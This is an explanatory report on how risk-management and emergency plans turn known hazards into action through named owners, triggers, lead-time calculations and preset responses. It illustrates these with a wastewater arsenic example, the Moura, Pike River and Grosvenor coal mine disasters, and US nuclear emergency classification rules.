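# Named Responsibility and Triggered Actions in Risk-Management and Emergency Plans

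## What a plan needs to turn a known hazard into action

A risk-management plan describes what could go wrong in an organisation's work and what the organisation intends to do about it. An emergency plan is narrower and covers what people do once something has begun to go wrong. Coal mines, nuclear power stations, banks, health ministries, flood-warning services and AI developers all write such plans, often because a law or regulator requires it. A recurring problem is that an organisation can know of a hazard, write it down and still not act in time.

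Preventing harm from a known hazard takes several steps, and any of them can fail even if the others succeed. First, someone identifies the hazard, meaning anything that could cause serious harm, such as gas in a mine. The organisation then names a risk owner, the one person or post responsible for making sure that somebody deals with it. It also agrees in advance on a trigger, which is an observable condition, and on the preset action that the trigger requires. When the condition arises, someone carries out the action. Finally, someone closes the finding by showing that the weakness has gone. If the risk has no owner, nobody has to respond to an alarm. An owner who has no trigger must decide afresh each day whether things are bad enough to act, usually with incomplete data and other work waiting.

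A single clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's chemical plant rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written operating procedures that state the conditions for an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to qualified operators. Operators therefore know before an emergency when a shutdown is required and who must carry it out.

### Finding hazards and writing them down

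Organisations find many of their hazards through structured reviews. OSHA lists the methods that a chemical plant may use, most of which work by making a team ask questions it would otherwise skip. In a What-If review, the team asks what would happen if a pump stopped or a delivery contained the wrong chemical. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through the plant section by section and considers departures from the design, such as too much flow, too little, none, or flow in reverse. Failure mode and effects analysis involves working out how each component can fail and what would happen as a result. Fault tree analysis starts with an imagined accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The team must include someone with experience of the specific process and someone who knows the method, and a team must update the analysis at least every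 five years.

The results usually go into a risk register, a list of hazards with a likelihood, a severity and a planned response for each. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical register for computer security. Its template has twelve columns, including the risk's description, likelihood, impact, response and response cost, owner and status. The description has to tie a cause to a consequence. NIST gives "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry that nobody can analyse. People can estimate the risk if the entry describes a hurricane pushing a storm surge into the data centre and ruining the file servers.

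Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a risk score. If each is rated from 1 to 5, a hazard with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10. The score is used to rank hazards when money and attention are short. Even for ranking it has well-known weaknesses, such as giving a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). Its main defect for turning a hazard into action is that it does not account for time, so a hazard that scores 10 when it enters the register still scores 10 the day before the accident.

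Risk registers differ in what else they leave out. NIST's template has a column for an owner but none for a trigger or a deadline; completion dates and warning indicators go into a separate "risk detail record", which an organisation might not keep. EPA Victoria, the Australian state's environment regulator, recommends eleven columns, from the activity and its location to future controls, in *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program* (2026), a guideline for sites that need its permission to operate. Risk owners and target dates appear only in a further list of what a site "may also wish to include", so a site could fill in every recommended column without naming anyone. The guideline does ask elsewhere for a table of triggers and actions, and for a "duly authorised officer" to sign the whole document, but that signature is a poor substitute for naming an owner for each risk.

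The simplest form covers more of the steps from hazard to action than either. The *Risk assessment template* (2019) from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, is a single page with columns for the further action needed, who will carry it out, by when, and "Done". This works for a hazard that can be fixed once, such as a missing guard rail, but less well for one that is tolerable today and may not be next month, because the form has nowhere to record what change would call for action.

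Plans often say only to "monitor" changeable hazards of that kind. An entry that ends there doesn't specify who checks the hazard, how often, which reading counts as bad, or what that person must then do. Every reading can look like a small change from the last one, and waiting for the next breaks no rule. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for its own departments, updated in June 2025, recommends that a chosen response include the proposed actions, the people accountable for approving and implementing them, the resources, early warning indicators, and start and finish dates. However, that list is one of the guidance's advisory "supporting principles", which departments need only consider when they judge whether they meet the mandatory ones.

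### Who does the work and who answers for it

The "who" column in the British template and the accompanying advice in HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk* both refer to the person who will carry out the action, who is often not the owner. A technician who takes a water sample has done the job once the sample reaches the laboratory. If the result comes back high and nobody reads it, the owner is at fault, not the technician, because the owner answers for the outcome, including the parts that other people perform.

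NIST separates these roles by name. The risk owner is accountable for the risk, a risk manager may look after the chosen response, and an "action owner" handles a specific task. It suggests setting them out in a RACI chart, a grid showing who is responsible for each activity, who is accountable, and whom to consult or inform. (In these charts "responsible" means doing the work and "accountable" means answering for it, which is not how most people use the words.)

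A committee makes a poor owner for a fast-moving hazard. It can act only when it meets, and between meetings each member can reasonably assume that another is handling the problem. The standard definition does not rule committees out, since ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management, allows the owner to be a "person or entity" (quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary). Committees are better suited to choosing the triggers, funding the remedies and questioning the owner afterwards. They can also receive warnings, if someone has decided in advance which warnings reach them. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* asks boards to agree triggers for bringing serious matters to them faster than routine reporting would. Passing a warning to someone with more authority under a stated rule is called escalation.

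If a plan names a post, such as the environment manager, rather than a person, the entry stays valid when someone resigns. But the post can be vacant, or its holder unreachable. US rules for offshore oil and gas address this problem. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an "ultimate work authority", which an operator assigns to an individual or a position to make final decisions about work on a facility. A further rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for UWA?*, requires that everyone know who holds this authority at all times, "including when that responsibility shifts to a different individual", so people must also know who the deputy is.

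The same rule gives the holder a decision right, the authority to take a given step without asking anyone else. In an emergency that threatens people or the environment, the holder may take whatever action he or she judges most effective. Without that right, an owner who sees the trigger can only report it upwards, and waiting for a reply uses up time available for the remedy. A companion rule on stopping work, reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile, makes stopping easier than restarting. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. Work resumes only when the holder of ultimate work authority decides that the danger has passed, and a written record of that decision must follow.

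Authority is of little use to an owner who has no spare parts, contractor or budget. The eCFR rules require management to provide the "necessary resources" as well as to demand accountability. A preset action that depends on a purchase order has to wait for the order, which takes longer than the action itself.

### How early a trigger must come

EPA Victoria's *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program* includes an appendix on triggers, which gives the example of an industrial plant that treats and discharges its wastewater. Arsenic in the discharged water should not exceed 0.01 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The regulator suggests triggers at 75%, 85% and 95% of that limit (0.0075, 0.0085 and 0.0095 mg/L) so that the operator can act before the water exceeds it.

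Whether they leave enough time depends on how fast the arsenic is rising. The lead time, which is the time between reaching the trigger and the harm it warns of, follows from a short division if the rise is steady:

lead time = (limit − trigger) ÷ rate of rise

Suppose the plant's filter bed is wearing out, the concentration is rising by 0.0005 mg/L a day, and replacing the bed takes four days. Both figures are illustrative; a real plant would take the rate from the fastest rise in its own records.

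| Trigger | Concentration (mg/L) | Room below the limit (mg/L) | Lead time | If a four-day remedy starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 5 days | Finishes 1 day before the limit |
| 85% | 0.0085 | 0.0015 | 3 days | Finishes 1 day after the limit |
| 95% | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 1 day | Finishes 3 days after the limit |

Only the 75% trigger comes early enough. An operator who waits for 85% will be discharging water at 0.0105 mg/L by the time the new bed is working, and one who waits for 95% will reach 0.0115 mg/L, or 15% over the limit. The latest workable trigger is the limit minus four days' rise, which is 0.008 mg/L, or 80% of the limit. If the concentration rises by 0.0001 mg/L a day, all three triggers leave at least five days, but at 0.001 mg/L a day even the 75% trigger leaves only two and a half. Percentages of a limit are therefore a starting point, because a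 plant cannot tell whether they will work until it knows its own rate of rise.

For the lowest of these tiers, the regulator suggests checking the data, repeating the test or doing some maintenance. Further treatment and shutdown come only at the highest. Its example of a clear time limit is "re-sample within 7 days". At the assumed rate, a plant that took all seven days to confirm a reading at the 75% trigger would breach the limit two days before it had confirmation. It is sensible to check a surprising result, but here the plant has to start the remedy at the same time.

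A late trigger can still be useful if its action is fast. In another of EPA Victoria's examples, an incinerator's treatment system for nitrogen dioxide starts when the sensor reads above 200 mg/m³, which is the discharge limit. This leaves no lead time and is tolerable only because an alarm starts the treatment immediately. The equivalent for the arsenic plant is a valve that diverts the water to a tank. Diverting the water takes minutes, so it can wait for 85% even though a new filter bed cannot. The valve also covers the case where the formula works worst, a sudden failure in which the concentration jumps past every trigger between readings.

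Setting every trigger very low would buy more time, at the price of more false alarms, a trade that flood forecasters know well.

### From "monitor" to a complete entry

Many registers would record this hazard in an entry that only identifies it, such as "Arsenic in discharged water. Likelihood 3, severity 4, score 12. Environment committee to monitor and take action as required."

EPA Victoria's own sample tables do much better. In one, for acidic water discharged to a creek, a named officer must verify a low reading on a second sensor, and a quality officer must be told within 24 hours. If the flow exceeds 6,000 litres a day, the first officer shuts the discharge down. Mines use similar tables, known as trigger action response plans. In Western Australia, these must cover workers, supervisors and managers at each level, according to WorkSafe WA's *Principal mining hazard management plan*.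 Yet EPA Victoria says only that a site's program "may" document who is responsible for the actions, and neither of its sample tables names a deputy or sets a default action that applies if nobody decides otherwise within a set time.

Assuming one arsenic reading each morning and a discharge of 3,000 litres a day, a complete entry for the imagined plant might read as follows:

| Part of the entry | Content |
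|---|---|
| Hazard | A worn filter bed lets arsenic above 0.01 mg/L into the creek |
| Owner | Environment manager, with name and telephone number |
| Deputy | Operations manager, who takes over during leave or if the owner does not answer within one hour |
| Trigger at 0.0075 mg/L | The shift supervisor calls the owner within one hour and takes a second sample that day. The owner starts replacing the filter bed within four hours of the reading, without waiting for the second result |
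| Trigger at 0.0085 mg/L | The shift supervisor diverts the discharge to the holding tank within one hour, then tells the owner |
| Trigger at 0.0095 mg/L | The shift supervisor shuts down the process feeding the treatment plant within one hour. The owner tells the site director and checks the duty to notify the regulator that day |
| Default action | If the log shows no start on the filter bed four hours after the first trigger, the shift supervisor diverts the discharge. If the tank reaches 80% full, the supervisor shuts down the process |
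| Decision right | The owner, the deputy and the shift supervisor may each stop the discharge or the process without asking anyone. Only the owner or deputy may restart either, in writing |
| Resources | A spare filter bed on site, a contractor on call, and an empty 15,000-litre tank |
| Closing the finding | Seven consecutive daily readings below 0.0075 mg/L, a written cause, and the signature of a quality officer who did none of the work |

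The entry needs more than one trigger because work started at the first can finish too late. If the arsenic passes 0.0075 mg/L just after the morning reading, nobody learns of it for a day. With four hours allowed for starting and four days for the work, the new bed is ready four hours after the water would have passed the limit. The second trigger, 0.0085 mg/L, covers that gap. The concentration reaches it two days after passing the first, and a morning reading shows this within another day, so the supervisor diverts the water while it is still at or just above 0.009 mg/L. The tank holds five days' discharge and reaches its 80% mark after four, so it can easily hold the diverted water until the new bed is ready.

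The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect. OSHA requires chemical plants to have a written schedule for the actions that follow from a hazard review, and to keep the documented resolution of its recommendations for the life of the process. At a new plant, the employer must resolve or implement the recommendations before start-up, so an open one delays production, which gives managers a reason to care about it. *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations*, from the consultancy Primatech, reports that OSHA also accepts a recommendation as resolved if the employer has "justifiably" declined it. An inspector can at least challenge a refusal that gives reasons. A schedule alone is weaker evidence. The offshore rules define a corrective action plan as a "scheduled plan" to correct deficiencies, and an operator can have such a plan in perfect order while every deficiency in it remains.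 At the arsenic plant, the seven readings show whether the new filter bed worked, whereas a delivery note would show only that someone had bought it.

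## Coal mines: gas readings, written triggers and withdrawal of workers

Underground coal mines use tables much like the one for the arsenic plant, but a gas explosion can kill people within seconds, so the most important preset action is to withdraw workers before one happens. Coal seams give off methane, which is explosive at 5% to 15% of the air, according to Fastmarkets' *Pike River tragedy caused by poor management*. Some coal also heats up by reacting with oxygen, and if the heat cannot escape, this spontaneous combustion can ignite the methane. Miners call the early stage a heating. It gives off carbon monoxide and sometimes a tarry smell or a haze, but diesel engines and slow, harmless oxidation can produce similar signs. Without an agreed trigger, an official can therefore nearly always attribute the signs to a harmless cause.

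Mines call these tables trigger action response plans (TARPs). They are part of the hazard management plans that a Queensland inquiry recommended after an explosion at the Moura No. 2 mine in 1994.

### Moura No. 2: many signs and no owner

The explosion, late on 7 August 1994, killed 11 of the 21 people underground. It began in 512 Panel, a block of coal where mining had finished two days earlier. The Queensland Warden's inquiry concluded in its *Report on an Accident at Moura No 2 Underground Mine* (1996) that a heating had ignited methane that had built up after workers sealed the panel.

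Managers knew the seam could catch fire by itself. They believed the coal needed at least six months to heat up, and they planned to extract the panel in three or four months. In the panel's risk assessment, 42 entries concerned machinery and one concerned spontaneous combustion. The controls listed for spontaneous combustion were the panel's short life and continuous gas monitoring.

Signs of trouble appeared over seven weeks. Most came from deputies, the mine officials who inspect a section during each shift, or from undermanagers, who run the shifts.

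| Date (1994) | Sign | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | An undermanager noticed a slight tar smell | He left it out of his written report |
| 24 June | A deputy recorded a strong "benzene" type smell | No undermanager countersigned the report, and every other official later denied knowing of it |
| 22 July | A hand-held detector showed 8 parts per million (ppm) of carbon monoxide; the fixed monitor showed about 6 | Three men inspected the panel, measured about 5 ppm and treated the higher reading as an anomaly |
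| 2–6 August | The fixed monitor raised alarms at 7 ppm and later at 8 ppm | Staff generally took hours to acknowledge them, and someone unknown reset the alarm level |
| 5 August | A deputy recorded a strong tar smell deep in the panel | Apparently nobody went back to that spot |
| 6 August | A deputy and an undermanager saw haze | Managers brought forward the sealing of the panel |

The carbon monoxide readings looked small because a large flow of air was diluting the gas. A better measure is the "CO make", the amount of carbon monoxide that the panel produces each minute:

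CO make = carbon monoxide concentration × airflow

About 40 cubic metres of air a second flowed through the panel's main return, the airway that carries used air out. At that flow, each extra 1 ppm of carbon monoxide means another 2.4 litres of the gas a minute, so a rise from 6 to 8 ppm adds nearly 5 litres a minute. A published Australian guide gave 10 litres a minute as a reason to investigate and 20 as a sign of considerable danger, although one of its authors told the inquiry that these figures were only approximate. On 22 July the panel's CO make, the volume of carbon monoxide it produced each minute, was 18.98 litres. A previous manager had sealed another panel at 12 litres a minute and had told his successor, who never made that figure a trigger.

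After 22 July the acting manager asked for daily readings. Deputies took them every shift for two weeks, some without knowing why. The calculations stopped on 26 July, when the engineer who had set up the worksheet went on sick leave. If anyone had continued them, the result for the day shift of 6 August would have been 21.04. Many at the mine were in any case waiting for a sharp rise in carbon monoxide, which never came. The previous manager testified that a heating in 1986 had produced such a rise "and, as we know, that's too late."

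Workers finished sealing the panel at about 1:15 a.m. on Sunday 7 August. Sealing eventually deprives a heating of oxygen, but methane builds up first, and for a time the trapped mixture can explode. On Sunday afternoon a deputy saw from the monitor that this period would begin between 11:30 p.m. and midnight. The explosion occurred at about 11:35 p.m.

Working while a sealed panel passed through its explosive period was normal practice at Moura. The night shift went underground at about 10:20 p.m. Their undermanager had asked two superiors that day how to handle the matter. The mine manager replied that nobody should be forced to go down. The undermanager in charge told him, in effect, not to raise the subject unless the men did. He assumed that they already knew about the smells and the haze through the mine's "grapevine". The inquiry found that managers never decided whether the men should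 go down.

The evidence of a heating was less clear at the time than the table suggests. The inquiry thought that hindsight had probably coloured some of the witnesses' accounts, so it gave more weight to what people had written down beforehand. A CO make of 19 can come from either a small, hot patch of coal or a large area oxidising harmlessly. But the monitor showed the approximate hour at which the panel would become explosive, and a rule against being underground during that period would have applied whether or not managers believed there was a heating.

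The inquiry recommended that every mine have a spontaneous combustion management plan as a condition of operating, with clear responsibilities for evaluating information and acting on it. Rules for gas alarms should state who may change an alarm level, who acknowledges an alarm and who starts the response. At Moura, staff could acknowledge an alarm by typing any two digits, so the log did not show who had done so. The inquiry also recommended giving ventilation officers statutory duties, since Moura's officer did little beyond taking measurements and keeping records.

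The inquiry recommended that the law require each mine to have a protocol for withdrawing people when conditions warrant it. After a sealing, nobody should stay in or enter the mine until the manager has written consent from the district inspector. This rule would keep people out by default and give the decision to the inspector, who has no production target.

### Choosing the levels

By 2009, TARPs were an established part of mines' hazard plans, but many were poor. In *Trigger Action Response Plans (TARPs) in Underground Coal Mines* (2009), David Cliff, a University of Queensland researcher who had advised and observed mines, joked that many plans amounted to telling the ventilation officer when conditions were abnormal, telling the same officer again when they were "really abnormal", and then evacuating. Mines planned no other action before evacuation because early action costs money and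 because they assumed hazards would develop slowly enough for them to catch up.

Cliff recommends three levels above normal:

- **Advisory.** Staff confirm the reading, take more samples, inspect the seals and prepare for inertisation, which means pumping in an inert gas to displace oxygen.
- **Alert.** Inertisation starts, and the mine gets ready to evacuate. Staff keep track of where everyone is and leave equipment in a safe state.
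- **Evacuate.** People leave in an orderly way. As they go, staff set up whatever sampling they will need to judge when it is safe to return.

Setting each level requires knowing what is normal, which varies from place to place within a mine. At one mine, CO make rose and fell in a saw-tooth pattern as the coal face moved away from an open seal and then reached the next one. A single fixed trigger there could set off alarms because of the face's position alone. Cliff reports that some mines have had to evacuate because they copied their triggers from other mines or did not update them for a new panel.

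How fast a gas concentration rises can matter more than how high it gets. Cliff compared 512 Panel at Moura, after it was sealed, with a panel sealed there earlier. Just before the explosion, carbon monoxide in 512 Panel was no higher than the level reached in the earlier panel, but it had risen more than four times as fast. A trigger based only on concentration could have missed the faster rise. The rate of rise also determines how long people have to respond, as the lead-time calculation in the previous section showed.

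Triggers also become less effective when mines get used to them. Cliff knew of mines that had spent many months at the advisory level. He suggests that a mine should move automatically to the next level after, say, a week, unless a detailed analysis shows that the trigger was wrong. He also reports that when readings approach the evacuation level, one of the most common responses is to hold a meeting and raise that level. He proposes reviewing triggers only when conditions are normal. Cliff gives no counts, so his paper is better evidence that these practices occur than of how common they are.

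### A sealed-area TARP, row by row

*Guidance for a Hazard Management System for Mines* (2013), published by New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which was then responsible for workplace safety, includes an example TARP from an Australian mine. The plan covers old, sealed workings where the gas contains too much methane and too little oxygen to explode. Air leaking in could feed a heating and make the mixture explosive again. "Explosibility" in the table is a percentage score for how close the mixture is to being explosive. Ethylene matters because coal gives it off only when already hot, at roughly 120 to 180°C according to the plan. The table below condenses the main duties.

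| | Normal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Oxygen below 8%, or explosibility below 60% | Oxygen 8–12%, explosibility 60–75%, or carbon monoxide above 200 ppm | Oxygen above 12%, explosibility 75–90%, or carbon monoxide above 300 ppm | Explosibility above 90%, together with ethylene above 3 ppm or carbon monoxide above 400 ppm |
| Miner | Works as instructed; reports tarry smells, haze or smoke | Same | Same | Same |
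| Control room officer | Monitors gas and circulates results | Tells the shift supervisor and logs the alarm; tells the ventilation officer on that officer's return to site | Analyses new samples urgently; tells the ventilation officer as soon as practicable | Tells the ventilation officer and manager; starts the emergency response on the advice of the manager and incident team |
| Shift supervisor | No separate duty | Sends an official to investigate | Makes sure that the ventilation officer's remedy goes ahead | Joins the incident team as required; starts the emergency response on its advice and the manager's |
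| Ventilation officer | Sets the alarm levels and maintains the monitor | Reviews the results with the manager | Calls a review committee; tests the inertisation unit and alerts its operators | Joins the incident team as required |
| Mine manager | Attends a fortnightly review | Agrees any response with the ventilation officer | Prepares for Level 3; notifies the site's senior executive and safety representative | Confirms the status and sets up the incident team |

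This plan would have closed several of the gaps at Moura. At every level, a miner who smells tar must report it, and the holder of a named post must investigate once an alarm is confirmed. Confirmation requires three samples within 12 hours, or alarms in three consecutive cycles of the fixed monitor. Moura's monitor returned to each sampling point about every 12 minutes, so confirmation by monitor would take around half an hour on a similar system.

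The plan's main weakness is that none of its boxes contains an instruction to leave the mine. At Level 3 the shift supervisor waits for advice from a manager and an incident team that may not have met yet. The emergency procedure may cover evacuation, but a supervisor on a night shift could not tell from this table whether to withdraw people. The table also does not cover returning to work.

Some of the triggers are also badly drafted. A sealed area with 13% oxygen and an explosibility of 50% counts as both Normal and Level 2. Level 3 requires two conditions at once, so an area with an explosibility of 95% does not reach it if carbon monoxide is at 390 ppm and ethylene at 2 ppm. At Level 1, the ventilation officer may not hear of the alarm until after the weekend. The plan also calls for inertisation preparations one level later than Cliff advises. At Level 1, the ventilation officer must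 discuss with the manager whether to raise the alarm settings to the Level 2 and Level 3 triggers.

Guidance from Ontario covers deadlines and the return to work better. Workplace Safety North's *Reference Document for Developing Trigger Action Response Plan (TARP)* (2025) is for metal mines, where the main danger is rock bursting out of the walls under stress. In one example table, a worker who finds that between 5 and 50 tonnes of rock have fallen in a new tunnel must stop work, barricade the area and tell a supervisor immediately. The mine's rock specialists and operations staff must agree on a remedy before work resumes. After a large seismic event, a barricaded area stays shut until the specialists approve a re-entry permit, and even a supervisor needs that clearance to go in and inspect.

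Many of the Ontario triggers come too late to prevent harm. In several tables, Level 3 begins with a serious or fatal injury. The seismic tables are more useful because an event above a set magnitude triggers an automatic email to the control room and the specialists before anyone has reported damage.

### Pike River: a warning a day

Pike River, a new mine in a gassy seam on the West Coast of New Zealand, exploded on 19 November 2010, killing 29 men; two others escaped. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, in its *Commission's Report* (2012), counted 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lesser amounts in the 48 days before the explosion, an average of one report a day. Deputies and workers underground made these reports.

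The mine's fixed instruments provided much less information. Its 2008 ventilation plan called for continuous monitoring and required the ventilation engineer to choose the sampling points and set an alarm level for each. On the day of the explosion, one working sensor in the return airway was sending readings to the surface. The Royal Commission estimated that Queensland law would probably have required seven sensors in the area beyond the ventilation shaft, where Pike River had none. An expert panel from the official investigation thought that Pike River needed a minimum of two working sensors in that airway before anyone mined there, and that high readings should have set off an alarm and been able to switch off the underground fan.

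The reports did not lead anyone who could have closed the mine to do so. Four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the board of directors that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. The government's inspector, Kevin Poynter, visited on 2 November. He testified that he never learned of a shift report, written five days before his visit, that described a lot of methane around machinery, as International Coal News reported. Nor did anyone tell him about October's methane spikes at the top of the ventilation shaft. The hearing also covered spikes of 1.5% to 2.5% in the weeks before the explosion. Poynter said the company should have reported every one, according to RNZ's *Methane spikes recorded before Pike River explosions* (2011).

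On the last morning, work continued despite a warning. A crew cutting a new roadway broke into an old borehole, methane rose to 3.5% of the surrounding air, and the cutting machine tripped out. The Royal Commission described how the crew dispersed the gas with a fan and plugged the hole. By the end of the shift, they had cut three metres of roadway. These measures did not improve the mine's overall ventilation, which could not cope with tunnelling, drilling and high-pressure water mining all at once.

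Stopping the mine required someone to review the reports together and have a duty to act on how many there were. A rule that closed the mine after, say, three explosive readings in a week would have stopped it without anyone having to judge whether the latest reading was serious. The Royal Commission blamed directors and executives for paying too little attention to safety during a drive for production. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* records the Commission's finding that mining should have stopped until the company could manage the risks.

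### Grosvenor: triggers without a limit on production

The Grosvenor mine, near Moranbah in Queensland, had modern gas monitoring and written TARPs. On 6 May 2020 a methane explosion there badly burned five miners, all of whom survived. They were working on a longwall, a long coal face where a machine cuts back and forth and the roof collapses behind it. The collapsed area, the goaf, fills with methane, which the mine drains through wells from the surface.

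*Report Part II* (Martin and Clough, 2021), the final report of Queensland's Coal Mining Board of Inquiry, examined all 27 incidents in which methane exceeded its permitted level at Grosvenor between July 2019 and the accident. An earlier longwall at the mine had 32 such incidents by May 2018, 60% of all those in Queensland.

| Period | Longwall | Incidents | Main underlying cause, according to the Board |
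|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to early May 2018 | 102 | 32 | In most cases, failure of the gas drainage system |
| July to November 2019 | 103 | 13 | In 12, production released more gas than the drainage system could remove; in one, a badly managed ventilation change |
| 18–23 March 2020 | 104 | 7 | Too little drainage before mining, and more gas than predicted |
| 4–21 April 2020 | 104 | 7 | Production released more gas than the drainage system could remove |

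The immediate causes included roof falls, low air pressure, a blocked well and a machine pausing where it obstructed the airflow. The mine's own investigations of the 2019 incidents found that its drainage system could not keep up with production, yet its managers took no timely and meaningful action.

They then started Longwall 104 with less gas drainage than planned. Advisers had warned that a seam above the one being mined would supply 43% of the gas. An attempt to drain that seam in advance failed, and managers abandoned the replacement wells partly because the contractors could not finish them before production was due to start. Nobody carried out a new risk assessment. Once mining began, the panel gave off at least 65% more gas a day than the previous panel. More drainage equipment was on order for June.

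Martin and Clough calculated that the drainage system could support about 70,000 tonnes of coal a week, or 10,000 a day. The company had budgeted for 100,000 a week, 43% more, and its chief executive testified that this was already a reduction, partly to control gas. All but one of the 14 incidents on Longwall 104 happened on days when the mine cut substantially more than 10,000 tonnes, and the exception followed several such days. That correlation alone would mean little if the mine cut that much on most days. The capacity figure is stronger evidence because it gives a reason to expect too much gas at those rates.

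The chief executive also said that he expected senior managers to slow production whenever it exceeded drainage capacity. They did not, and nobody had set a daily or weekly limit. Between 1 and 3 May, managers exchanged emails describing gas emissions as "almost to the point of bordering on being unmanageable". One manager raised the idea of cutting less coal, but nobody pursued it. The mine's most senior manager wanted to drain the gas faster and "keep cutting" to get through a stretch of bad roof. The roof TARP did reach Level 3 on 2 May. A review team met that afternoon, and the mine produced no coal the next day while workers pumped resin into the broken rock.

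Production pressure and the response to exceedances were therefore more at fault than any lack of alarms. People noticed and investigated the exceedances, but no step in the response reduced how much coal the mine was cutting. A preset limit of 70,000 tonnes a week, in force until the new drainage equipment arrived, would have taken the decision whether to slow production away from managers who had a production target to meet.

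The methane triggers had a separate weakness. Before the explosion, the fixed sensors at the face and in the return airway read less than 1% methane, so no exceedance alarm could have cleared the area in time. Martin and Clough concluded that the first of two blasts was probably methane exploding inside the goaf, and they found subtle signs of a small, intense heating there. One was ethylene, which the mine's laboratory equipment had regularly detected at less than 1 ppm. That level would not have triggered MBIE's published sealed-area TARP, although it is meant for a different kind of area. Draining methane faster tends to draw air into the goaf, which encourages heating. Grosvenor's managers had scheduled a risk assessment of this side effect to be finished by 31 May, more than three weeks after the explosion.

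### What the law changed

New Zealand's government created WorkSafe New Zealand in 2013, after the Pike River report recommended a separate agency for workplace safety. MBIE's 2013 guidance made TARPs, or an equivalent system, an integral part of a mine's plan for each major hazard that needs monitoring. It also told mine managers to review those plans at least once a year and audit them at least every two years. The guidance was not binding, but a mine that did not follow it had to be able to show that it met its legal duties in some other way.

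Queensland extended the offence of industrial manslaughter to mining in 2020. The World Socialist Web Site (2021), a far-left outlet critical of the mining unions, reported that convictions under the state's industrial manslaughter laws were "all but non-existent". The offence may make executives more careful, but it applies only after someone has died, so it could not have covered the injuries at Grosvenor or the 27 exceedances before them. Martin and Clough also criticised the state's mine inspectors. The Board found that the inspectors gave Longwall 104 less attention than it warranted, even allowing for their incomplete information about it.

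Since September 2023, section 71.1 of Ontario's mining regulation has provided for written seismic risk management programmes. Workplace Safety North's guide, whose committee list dates from December 2025, is meant to help mines write the trigger action response plans (TARPs) that form part of these programmes. The guide is advisory, and each company sets its own figures. A company should check the figures in the guide's example table before copying it, because they leave a gap. For rock falling in an open stope, a large cavity that workers do not enter, less than 5 tonnes is normal and more than 50 tonnes is Level 1, so a fall of 20 tonnes that damages no equipment has no level.

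## Nuclear power stations: emergency classes and the Fukushima tsunami estimate

US nuclear power stations have tighter rules than the mines had for making decisions based on instrument readings. A written table lists the relevant readings, and one person on shift has 15 minutes to decide what they mean. These rules deal with sudden events, such as a power failure, and are little help with problems that emerge slowly, such as research suggesting that a station's flood defences are too low. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan, had an estimate in 2008 suggesting that the station's defences were too low, but it had built nothing in response when a tsunami flooded the station on 11 March 2011.

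### Four classes and the readings behind them

The American system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. The staff took nearly three hours to declare an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a formal review of emergency planning that June. It then issued a rule that made a station's licence depend on the state and local emergency plans around it as well as its own. In December 1979 the president put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of planning outside the stations, according to an agreement between the two agencies posted on CustomsMobile.

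The NRC, the nuclear regulator, sets out four classes of emergency on its web page *Emergency Classification*. The classes group events by their possible consequences and the response they call for, so the choice of class largely determines what everyone does next. Stations share this framework but differ in the details, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, which describes a Georgia station's plan that the group obtained through a freedom of information request.

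Emergency action levels determine which class an event belongs to. A 274-page procedure for the Cooper station in Nebraska, on the NRC's website, defines them as the station's own indications, conditions or instrument readings. Under the procedure, staff should not delay a classification to consult the explanatory part.

Stations can base their levels on NEI 99-01, an NRC-endorsed method from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. The method turns a general "initiating condition", such as a loss of power, into something that the control room can observe. The table shows the sixth revision's levels for power loss at a running reactor. An emergency bus is a switchboard that feeds safety equipment. The last column draws on advice to residents from Louisiana's emergency office (GOHSEP), in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, and from Matagorda County in Texas.

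| Class | Condition of the station | Power-loss trigger | What residents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining | No outside power to the emergency buses for 15 minutes | Nothing |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have | Only one source of alternating current (AC) left for 15 minutes | Nothing |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failure, actual or likely, of systems that protect the public | No AC power from any source for 15 minutes | Prepare to act |
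| General Emergency | Conditions threaten people outside the station | No AC power, and either it is unlikely to return within a set number of hours or the core is not being cooled; or no AC power and no vital battery power for 15 minutes | Shelter or evacuate as officials direct |

NEI added the battery trigger after Fukushima. An emergency table that depends on instruments is useless if the instruments lose power, so that loss of power has to be a trigger too.

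### Fifteen minutes to declare, fifteen to notify

Appendix E of the US reactor regulations sets two time limits (eCFR, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*). A station must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after the control room has indications that conditions have passed an action level, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. The first limit became a regulation only in 2011, through a final rule that also forbids stations to use the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration (Federal Register, 2011).

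The licensee must notify the NRC immediately after the state and local authorities, and no later than an hour after the declaration. *10 C.F.R. § 53.1630* sets the same one-hour limit for reactors licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and in June 2026 the online text of Part 50, which contains Appendix E, carried a notice that published amendments would change it.

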